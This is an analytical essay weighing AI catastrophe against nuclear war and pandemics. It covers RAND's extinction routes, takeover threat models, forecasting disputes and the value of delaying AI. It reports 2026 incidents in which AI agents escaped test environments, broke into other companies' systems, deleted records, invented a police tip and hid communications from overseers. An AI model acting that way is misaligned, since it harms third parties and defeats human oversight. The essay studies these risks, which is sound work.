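After a nuclear war the soot would eventually fall from the sky, and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. Even a small number of survivors would then have centuries to recover. But if a hostile AI system remained in control after a catastrophe, it could stop the survivors whenever they became strong enough to threaten it.

Human tyrants have never been that secure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that even the worst societies in history relied on people. That left people some influence, and a society that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. Dictators also grow old and die. An AI system that could repair its own hardware and run its own economy would not depend on people or die of old age.

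The difficulty with this premise is that an AI's control might not be lasting. Power stations, chips and cooling systems wear out, so an AI that destroyed the human economy before it could build a replacement might soon stop working. The survivors would then be in much the same position as after a nuclear war. Only an AI that had already automated its own upkeep could stay in control for centuries.

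Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems that tried to take power would necessarily succeed. They would need computers, money and equipment, and people would use other AI to help stop them. He can imagine people containing each of a series of worsening failures, such as AI systems stealing money or taking over infrastructure. After a frightening enough case, governments might agree to bans that now seem unrealistic. He mentions nuclear power, which several countries cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which scientists have avoided mostly for ethical reasons.

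RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger safety cultures and systems with security designed in from the start, among other measures. Planning a response makes sense only if people can still regain control after some of these incidents.

People might still be able to eliminate an AI system that had spread widely. Carlsmith raises the possibility that this would require shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. That would be a disaster, since food supplies, hospitals and power grids now depend on computers, but people could rebuild afterwards. Governments might not agree to do it in time, however. If they refused, people might end up sharing power with the system. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term aims would still have reasons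 to take more power.

### Alive but powerless

Carlsmith counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all people as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. He compares people in that position to chimpanzees, whose fate depends on human decisions they have no say in, even though no single person or government rules the world.

One objection is that a future run by AI might be good. Perhaps every sufficiently intelligent mind would recognize what is right and act on it, or would find that it benefits from cooperating. The systems might also be conscious and enjoy their lives. Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is partly compatible with this view, because he counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity".

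Carlsmith doesn't expect intelligence to produce good aims by itself. A program built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and wouldn't discover that it ought to win. He finds the argument from cooperation harder to judge, but thinks it unwise to rely on the kindness of systems much more powerful than people. He accepts that sharing power with AI may one day be right, particularly if AI systems have interests that deserve protection, but he objects to developers forcing that outcome on everyone by accident.

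Someone who cares only about whether people survive can reject this premise and still worry about AI, but has less reason to rank it first. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes futures in which people survive but have lost control, while the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate excludes those futures.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A RAND team excluded such outcomes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They assessed only whether AI could cause human extinction, not how likely it was to try, and they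 didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

They considered three ways in which AI might try to do it.

| Route | What the RAND team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably couldn't kill everyone, even if AI launched every warhead | Too few weapons to reach or starve everybody |
| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would survive unless something else killed them |
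| Climate | Ordinary warming wouldn't be enough, but far more potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable | Production on a huge scale, hidden from international monitoring |

The nuclear result agrees with most of the evidence on soot and famine. Vermeer adds that even an attack on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Giving AI control of today's arsenals therefore wouldn't make them deadly enough to cause extinction. If AI is more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, it must be because of something other than its use of these weapons.

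The team noted that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But they thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them across the world. Some communities would cut themselves off, as people have done in past epidemics, so AI would have to find and kill them.

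The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to carry out any of these plans. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep itself running after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further work.

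Some of these abilities look closer than others. Vermeer says that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have observed that AI can scheme and deceive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's requirement that AI keep going without people may be the hardest to meet, since AI would need machines that could maintain power stations and much else.

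A list of four requirements can make extinction sound less likely than it is. If each capability had a 50% chance of appearing in some future system, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But a system clever enough to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at deceiving people. If the capabilities always appeared together, the chance of all four would be 50%. These percentages are also invented, and the RAND team didn't offer any.

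#### Support for both sides

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, and that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and pay for AI safety research, which would help with lesser dangers too.

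These findings support sceptics who think that extinction is much harder than people imagine. But the original hypothesis was demanding. Failing to find a conclusive route to extinction isn't evidence that no route exists, and the team came close to finding one. In the climate scenario, the physical effect would be enough to kill everyone, but it is uncertain whether AI could produce the gases without anyone stopping it.

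The finding that extinction would take deliberate effort also supports the premise about aims. In a nuclear war between governments, or after a virus escaped from a laboratory, nobody would be trying to kill the last survivors. If killing everyone requires continued effort after society has collapsed, a capable AI system with that aim would be more dangerous than either. This doesn't establish how likely AI is to become that capable or to have that aim.

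*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, argues that RAND should have focused on an earlier stage, when AI might take control. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 1 in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. In the same way, AI might take control after killing comparatively few people, or none if it relied on persuasion and hired help. It could then do anything to the survivors, with no time limit.

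The Dutch example omits that a large German army had already invaded, and that Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later. No outside force could liberate a world under AI control, so the example helps explain how control could begin more than how it might end. But the Observatory's main point still weakens RAND's list of requirements. Once people had lost the ability to resist, AI would no longer need to hide, and isolated communities could not hold out forever. AI would still need a reason to kill everyone, and either working machines or obedient people to keep it running.

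The Observatory also objects that the team considered only three routes, when a superintelligent system might invent others. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, that any AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should at least describe a strategy that would work. That request is fair but hard to meet if the worry is about technology nobody has invented. Three researchers failing to think of a method is weak evidence that a more capable mind would fail too, but suggesting that it might find some unspecified method is also weak evidence that it would succeed.

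The full report treats nuclear weapons as a greater danger than its headline conclusion suggests. According to the Observatory, it considers both the deception of officials who can order a launch and unauthorised control of nuclear systems to be serious risks. It rules out extinction because "a single nuclear winter" would probably leave survivors, but that reasoning doesn't cover what would happen if other disasters followed.

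### Slow harm

An AI catastrophe might happen without a takeover. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of CISAC, Stanford's security centre, think AI harm would be more like nuclear winter, and they reject the comparison with a sudden nuclear strike. They expect damage to spread from one system to another in ways that are hard to predict. They see this beginning already in disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that make people less sure what is real.

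Kasirzadeh develops this idea by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as cyberattacks, manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Ord's definition is hard to apply to accumulative catastrophes, because he describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. The 2022 tournament's five-year limit also excludes slow declines.

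Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose power even without a collapse or a hostile AI system. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI became better and cheaper at nearly all work, companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

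At first people might be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, while having less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities. That could end in extinction without any AI system aiming to cause it, so RAND's first requirement would not have to be met. But the people going hungry would still outnumber the owners of AI companies, and would have strong reason to revolt or vote for change before it was too late. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by then AI would have given governments too much influence over what people believed and did.

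If AI caused harm slowly, people would have time to notice and respond, which they wouldn't have in a nuclear attack. They could repair many of the early harms one at a time, by securing a power grid or changing a tax law. But they might not consider any single harm serious enough to justify stopping, and they might come to depend on systems they later want to remove. The cause of the damage might also be less obvious than it would be after a nuclear war.

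The chances of recovering from slow harm also depend on how that harm ends. An accumulative collapse could destroy data centres and chip factories along with everything else, leaving survivors to rebuild without an opponent, as they would after a nuclear war. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy keeps growing and the machines keep running, so there may never be a collapse that gives people a chance to start again. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, people would keep much of the influence that being needed gives them.

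## How likely is a catastrophe that has never happened?

The reasons to expect few survivors from an AI catastrophe matter only if such a catastrophe is reasonably likely. American atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and microbes have escaped from laboratories and killed people. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so the case that one will rests mostly on argument. Some scientists think that is reason enough to rank AI below nuclear war and laboratory accidents.

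Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, expressed this view in September 2026. *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article by Broad and Metz, quotes him comparing an AI that escapes and kills millions with a virus that does the same. "The worry is the virus," he said. But he was talking about millions of deaths, and about the present, since he thinks "we are very far away" from the kind of AI people fear. Someone could agree with him and still think, as the superforecasters did in 2022, that AI is the most likely of the three to kill everyone by 2100.

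### Fear of new dangers

James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave Broad and Metz a possible reason people might fear AI too much. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said. People think flying is more dangerous than driving, when the reverse is true, and AI is poorly understood and outside most people's control.

The article itself may contain an example. Broad and Metz write that scientists consider the risk of a pandemic wiping out most of humanity "low, if not zero", and support this with Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. A 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI would probably sound alarming.

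This bias could distort the ranking, but it might make people too calm about nuclear war rather than too frightened of AI. Hammitt can use counts of deaths on roads and in the air to show that people misjudge the risk of flying, but nobody can check fears of AI that way. People are also sometimes right to fear a technology more when it is new, as they were with flying, which was far more dangerous in its early decades than it is now.

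Other sceptics think the fear of AI came before the evidence. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when effective altruists there took up the subject. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers still fit every event into a story more than a decade old. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doom arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. He thinks AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. Business Today cites MIT Technology Review's reply that warning people about your own product is an odd way to market it. But some people might want to work on something that could end the world, so the reply is weaker against Guerrero-Saade's point about recruitment than against a charge of salesmanship.

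An early belief isn't necessarily wrong. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to make paper clips and turned the whole Earth into paper-clip factories to do so. In 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers because someone had told them to do well in an exam. Bostrom deserves some credit for describing so early how an AI could do harm in pursuit of an assigned goal. Korman's worry still applies, because people who already believe the story may treat an ordinary software failure as its beginning.

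### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a more detailed sceptical case. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that will change society over decades as people learn to use it. They expect safety concerns to slow its use wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars, which took more than twenty years of cautious development.

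They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. That would weaken their view of how capable AI can become, but not their objection to the published probabilities.

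*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, describes two ways to support a probability. A forecaster can count similar events, as insurers do with car crashes, or calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to larger ones and estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. The essay argues that neither method works for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

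A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives less than 1%, and so hugely overstates some rare dangers. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts will differ on only one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster will lose very little on each. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so forecasters who aren't sure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

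Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and researchers might be able to find out whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because its probability depends mostly on how events unfold, and further observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

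*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, rejects this distinction. It predicts that AI will start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, so it disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about nearly everything else too. It points out that nobody has objective odds for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%. An estimate based on counting past wars also wouldn't change if a president announced that he was about to launch nuclear weapons.

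AI Futures Project also draws a comparison with Covid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a debate between people who extrapolated the growth in cases, who turned out to be right, and people who trusted base rates and thought the worst outcomes unlikely. AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. Covid was also easy to forecast, because it had a measured growth rate and many earlier pandemics to compare it with. It is still a good example of people treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety.

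Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk also applies to more than AI. Nuclear war isn't speculative in their sense, but *extinction* by nuclear war is, because the true chance that a war would kill everyone might be zero, and research on soot and harvests could help to settle whether it is. The same is true of extinction by a laboratory pathogen. Because of the historical record, there is much better evidence about the chance of a nuclear war or laboratory accident than about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but hardly any better evidence about the chance that the event would kill everyone. Anyone who ranks AI lower because its extinction risk is speculative would have to discount the other two for the same reason, although perhaps not by as much.

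### What a clean record is worth

Years without a catastrophe are evidence of safety only if the catastrophe could have happened in those years. Governments could have started a nuclear war in almost any year since 1945, so the absence of one puts an upper limit of about 3.7% on the average yearly risk. The absence of an AI takeover puts no limit on the risk, because no system in those years could have carried one out. The record therefore allows for very high estimates of AI risk but doesn't support them, since it fits a risk of one in a million just as well as one in two.

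A clean record can also mislead because only survivors can see it. Imagine 1,000 copies of the world, each with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year. After 81 years, about 443 would have had no war. If war always killed everyone, only the people in those 443 worlds would be left, and they would all see a clean record. Survivors would see the same record if the yearly risk were only 0.01%, so they couldn't use it to tell which risk they had faced.

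Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, so its absence from our history keeps most of its value as evidence. If each war killed 60% of people, the 557 worlds that had one would still contain many survivors, and about a third of all the people alive across the 1,000 worlds would have a nuclear war in their history. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the fact that only survivors can look back at the record, but the distortion grows with the deadliness of the event. The record is therefore useful evidence about how often nuclear wars happen or laboratory pandemics start, but much weaker evidence about how often anything kills everyone.

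### The AI containment failures of 2026

In 2026 AI developers began to have their own record of incidents. In July OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on a cybersecurity exam. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find something that would help them pass. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity on its own systems to 19 July.

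ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's engineers later traced the breach to a test on 7 May.

The harm was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, among other things. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said at a Hindustan Times conference in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

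OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the incident did not affect the company's products or its customers' data. It adds that the agents lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that a research prototype never intended for release was mainly responsible. This is only partly reassuring, because a company has to test its most capable systems before releasing them, so a dangerous system is likely to exist first in a test setting like this one.

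Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models were connected to the internet by mistake during tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar failure at Google in May.

| System | What it did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | Broke into Hugging Face | Reached customer datasets, credentials and a database |
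| Early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's system after trying and failing to abort | Read a user's personal information |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic internal research model | Compromised unrelated accounts | Backed off |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package | Real systems installed it |
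| Google's Gemini | Entered the systems of three companies | No further harm listed |

Some other incidents in 2026 didn't involve breaking into another organisation's systems. In July an Anthropic model invented a homicide tip and submitted it anonymously to the Philadelphia police, according to Tribune Online. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

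#### How many incidents there have been

There is no agreed count of AI loss-of-control incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, Hindustan Times reports. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. But the security company Manifold found only 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Manifold counts only harmful actions that the operator didn't intend, so the two organisations presumably count very different things.

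A rising count doesn't necessarily mean that each agent is becoming more dangerous, because companies are also using many more agents. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many hours the agents had run, much as Lipsitch and Inglesby needed to know the number of laboratory-years.

The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or admitted. In Manifold's cases, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, and fewer than a quarter of the incidents came with a full explanation of the cause.

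#### Whether they were near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to disaster but didn't. When an operator loaded the wrong tape at NORAD in 1979, real missiles were ready to launch, and a bad decision could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Nothing suggests that the agents of July 2026 could have done anything comparable. If nobody had stopped them, the result would probably have been a larger data breach. Their case is more like the many laboratory infections that never spread beyond one worker, in which the first safeguard failed but the later steps towards disaster didn't follow.

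The incidents are still evidence about loss of control because they met two of the conditions Bengio and colleagues set for it, a harmful tendency and an opportunity. Some agents overstepped their limits while pursuing an ordinary goal, and companies accidentally gave them the opportunity. None of the agents could stay out of human control once people responded.

Anyone who had assumed that leading companies could reliably contain their own test systems should now think a loss of control considerably more likely. People who had always expected such failures have less reason to change their estimate. Neither group has learned much about whether a loss of control would kill everyone. In the discussion summarised by Business Today, one contributor to MIT Technology Review still sees no realistic way for present-day AI to do so, while another is wary of saying this because several dangers people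 once dismissed have since become more plausible.

### Investment and rivalry

Even without a long record, we can ask which dangers people are working to increase. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do this in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that investors are spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and that private companies are competing to build more powerful systems and paying some of the engineers millions of dollars a year. Investors aren't spending that much on deadlier viruses, and private companies aren't competing to build larger bombs. If they were, nuclear war would be much more likely.

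Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, by the technology site Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI, and the total is less than 1% of the world's annual output. But no comparable sum goes into making pathogens more dangerous, and the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986.

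Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a nuclear power plant that makes more money the further its owners enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level it ignites the atmosphere. In their analogy, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each would rather take part than watch. Profits rise until the disaster, so no company has a commercial reason to stop.

The comparison assumes that a lethal threshold exists, which sceptics dispute. Money makes AI more capable, but some of it will also go into making systems more reliable, because customers want AI that does as they ask and doesn't, for example, delete their records. Spending figures can't show whether that reliability would last once a system no longer depended on its customers, which is the old question about misalignment. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, without offering a calculation,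 that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school.

Rivals also sometimes pull back. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads and then dismantled most of them. AI companies also held back at times in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in new safeguards. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry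 did not need to slow down.

OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release, so the Hindustan Times complaint that AI companies call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through is too harsh on OpenAI. But such decisions have been voluntary, made by individual companies mostly after something had gone wrong, and any company could reverse its decision.

Many industry leaders seem to doubt that they can slow down alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published the text of a statement whose signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the means to slow down later rather than slowing down now. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and co-founders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

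Some of their employees are very worried. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for the whole period to 2100. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's continued AI development despite such warnings from its own staff is better evidence for the power of rivalry than the spending figures.

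### Recurring and transition risk

A recurring risk is present every year that the hazard exists. Nuclear war is one, because governments might use nuclear weapons in any year that they have them. A transition risk arises mainly once, while people introduce something new. People usually treat the arrival of AI far more capable than humans as a transition risk, on the theory that the first such systems will either cause a catastrophe or turn out to be safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's terms, "state risks" for recurring risks and "step risks" for transition risks.

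If the chance of a disaster is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the earlier calculation for the years since 1945. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

P(at least one in *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% a year, this gives a 26% chance over 30 years and 63% over 100. The figure for a century is lower than the sum of the yearly chances because the sum also counts years after a disaster has already happened.

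The formula assumes a known *p*. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the chance of a disaster within a century is either 9.5% or 85%, which averages 47%, compared with 63% for a known yearly risk of 1%. People who are very unsure about a yearly risk will therefore overstate the long-run danger if they average the possible yearly risks before compounding.

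A longer horizon favours nuclear war in the ranking because its risk keeps accumulating, while a transition risk stops growing once the transition is over. If AI carries a single risk *A*, nuclear war catches up after

*n* = ln(1 − *A*) / ln(1 − *p*)

years. The table applies this to estimates from earlier sections. It treats the nuclear risk as constant and assumes that the AI figure covers the whole transition.

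| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Years until nuclear war catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | Over 10% of humanity dies | 12% by 2100 | 8% by 2100 | About 120 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.074% by 2100 | About 400 |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.55% by 2100 | About 430 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% in a century | 0.1% in a century | About 10,500 |

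On the experts' figures, nuclear war would overtake AI as a cause of mass death in the 2140s. It would not overtake AI as a cause of extinction until the 2400s at the earliest, and a forecast that assumes constant nuclear arsenals for four hundred years is unreliable. The choice of time horizon can therefore reverse the ranking for catastrophes, but it hardly affects the ranking for extinction within any period people can plan for.

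The nuclear risk may also not accumulate for that long. McAleese expects that a superintelligent system that shared human aims could remove most other existential risks, including nuclear war. If so, the nuclear risk would stop accumulating soon after the transition to advanced AI ended well. It would also stop if the transition ended in extinction. The total nuclear risk would catch up with the AI risk only if people survived the arrival of advanced AI and the nuclear threat continued much as before.

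AI may also be a recurring risk. Even if the first system were safe, later ones from other companies might not be, unless somebody prevented people from building dangerous systems. McAleese notes that AI would become a high recurring risk if computers became so cheap that anyone could build a superintelligence at home. A longer time horizon would then no longer favour ranking nuclear war as the greater threat.

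### Whether delaying AI would lower total risk

Even if AI is the largest danger, delaying it lowers the total risk only if the extra time for safety research reduces the danger from AI by more than the delay adds to other risks. Each year of delay would give researchers longer to work out how to make AI safe, but people would also face another year of nuclear, natural and other risks without whatever protection a safe superintelligence could offer.

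McAleese estimates how much risk delaying superintelligence would remove and how much other hazards would add in the meantime. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that about fifty years of research would reduce this almost to zero. Each year of delay would therefore remove about 1 percentage point of risk. For the other hazards, he uses Ord's estimates. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 per century each, while natural pandemics and all other natural hazards add little. Together these hazards add about 0.003 percentage points a year, some 300 times less than a year's delay would remove. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

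Engineered pandemics and new technologies other than AI could also bring transition risks. Ord's estimates put these at about 8% in total for the century, close to his 10% for AI. The main argument for developing AI faster is that a safe superintelligence, if it came first, could help people through the later dangers, which they would otherwise face unaided. McAleese thinks acceleration could be right if these other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

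On his own figures, however, delay is still the better choice. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the gain from a year's research. Waiting would be a mistake only if making AI safe took more than about 600 years at a steady pace, or if most of the possible gain came in the early years of research.

The result depends on the guess that each year of delay removes 1 percentage point of existential risk, which looks generous. At that rate, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would remove about 0.04 points, as much as nuclear war, climate change and all the other recurring hazards combined add in twelve years. But a pause helps only if researchers use the time to learn something they otherwise wouldn't have learned before building the system. McAleese expects safety research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer,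 because researchers will be studying the methods that the dangerous systems will use. If he is right, a delay shortly before those systems arrive would be worth more than one of the same length decades earlier.

Delay could even increase the risk from AI. While developers waited, computer chips would keep getting cheaper, so when work resumed, more companies and countries could afford to build a superintelligence. Smaller teams might have no safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find. Slowing hardware progress as well would avoid this, but chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

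McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development: slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people. Governments could then delay superintelligence without leaving themselves exposed to threats such as engineered pathogens in the meantime. This approach would require a great deal of cooperation between countries. A war between major powers could destroy that cooperation and start a race to build AI, even if the war did not come close to killing everyone.

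## Do machines give fewer warning signs than people under stress?

Pausing development or shutting down a system prevents a disaster only if somebody notices the danger in time. One argument for ranking AI first is that nobody might:

1. Nuclear and laboratory disasters usually pass through people, who give the orders or handle the microbes.
2. People under strain tend to show it.
3. Colleagues can notice the signs and step in.
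4. An AI system can fail with no visible change beforehand.

If all this is true, people are less likely to catch an AI failure than a human one.

No published work seems to make the argument in exactly this form, but each claim has supporters. *Man and Machine* (2013), a paper on trust in AI, credits human common sense with keeping the false radar alarm of 1960 from escalating, and warns that AI involves "invisible contingencies" whose seriousness ordinary people can't judge. The claims about strain and colleagues have shaped American biosecurity policy. In 2008 the FBI concluded that an Army scientist had carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001, and many of the proposals that followed aimed to identify dangerous laboratory workers before they could act, according to the National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009).

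*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Paul Martin used to run the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They compare human insiders, people who betray an organisation's trust, with AI systems that might do the same. They think security staff still struggle to find reliable early signs in people, and that it is "even harder" to know which signs to look for in AI. They are concerned with harms such as fraud and sabotage, and don't compare the chances of extinction.

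### People as a brake

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. According to one officer on board, Savitsky lost his temper and ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasilii Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Some other veterans doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing.

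If the officer's account is right, a man under strain showed it and a colleague stepped in, which fits the argument. But Arkhipov had been breathing the same air for just as long. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that short decision times and high stress are normal in a nuclear crisis. When everyone is under stress, colleagues can't tell from the signs of it who is about to make a mistake.

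In Stanislav Petrov's case, by contrast, the failure was in a machine. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. A siren sounded and his screen showed the single word "Launch" (World Economic Forum, 2018). Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

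Petrov's screen looked the same as it would have in a real attack. He caught the error because he had some idea of how a war would begin and could compare the satellite warning with radar data. People can therefore catch a machine's error even when the machine shows no sign of failing, if they have independent information and enough time to use it.

### Screening people for signs of trouble

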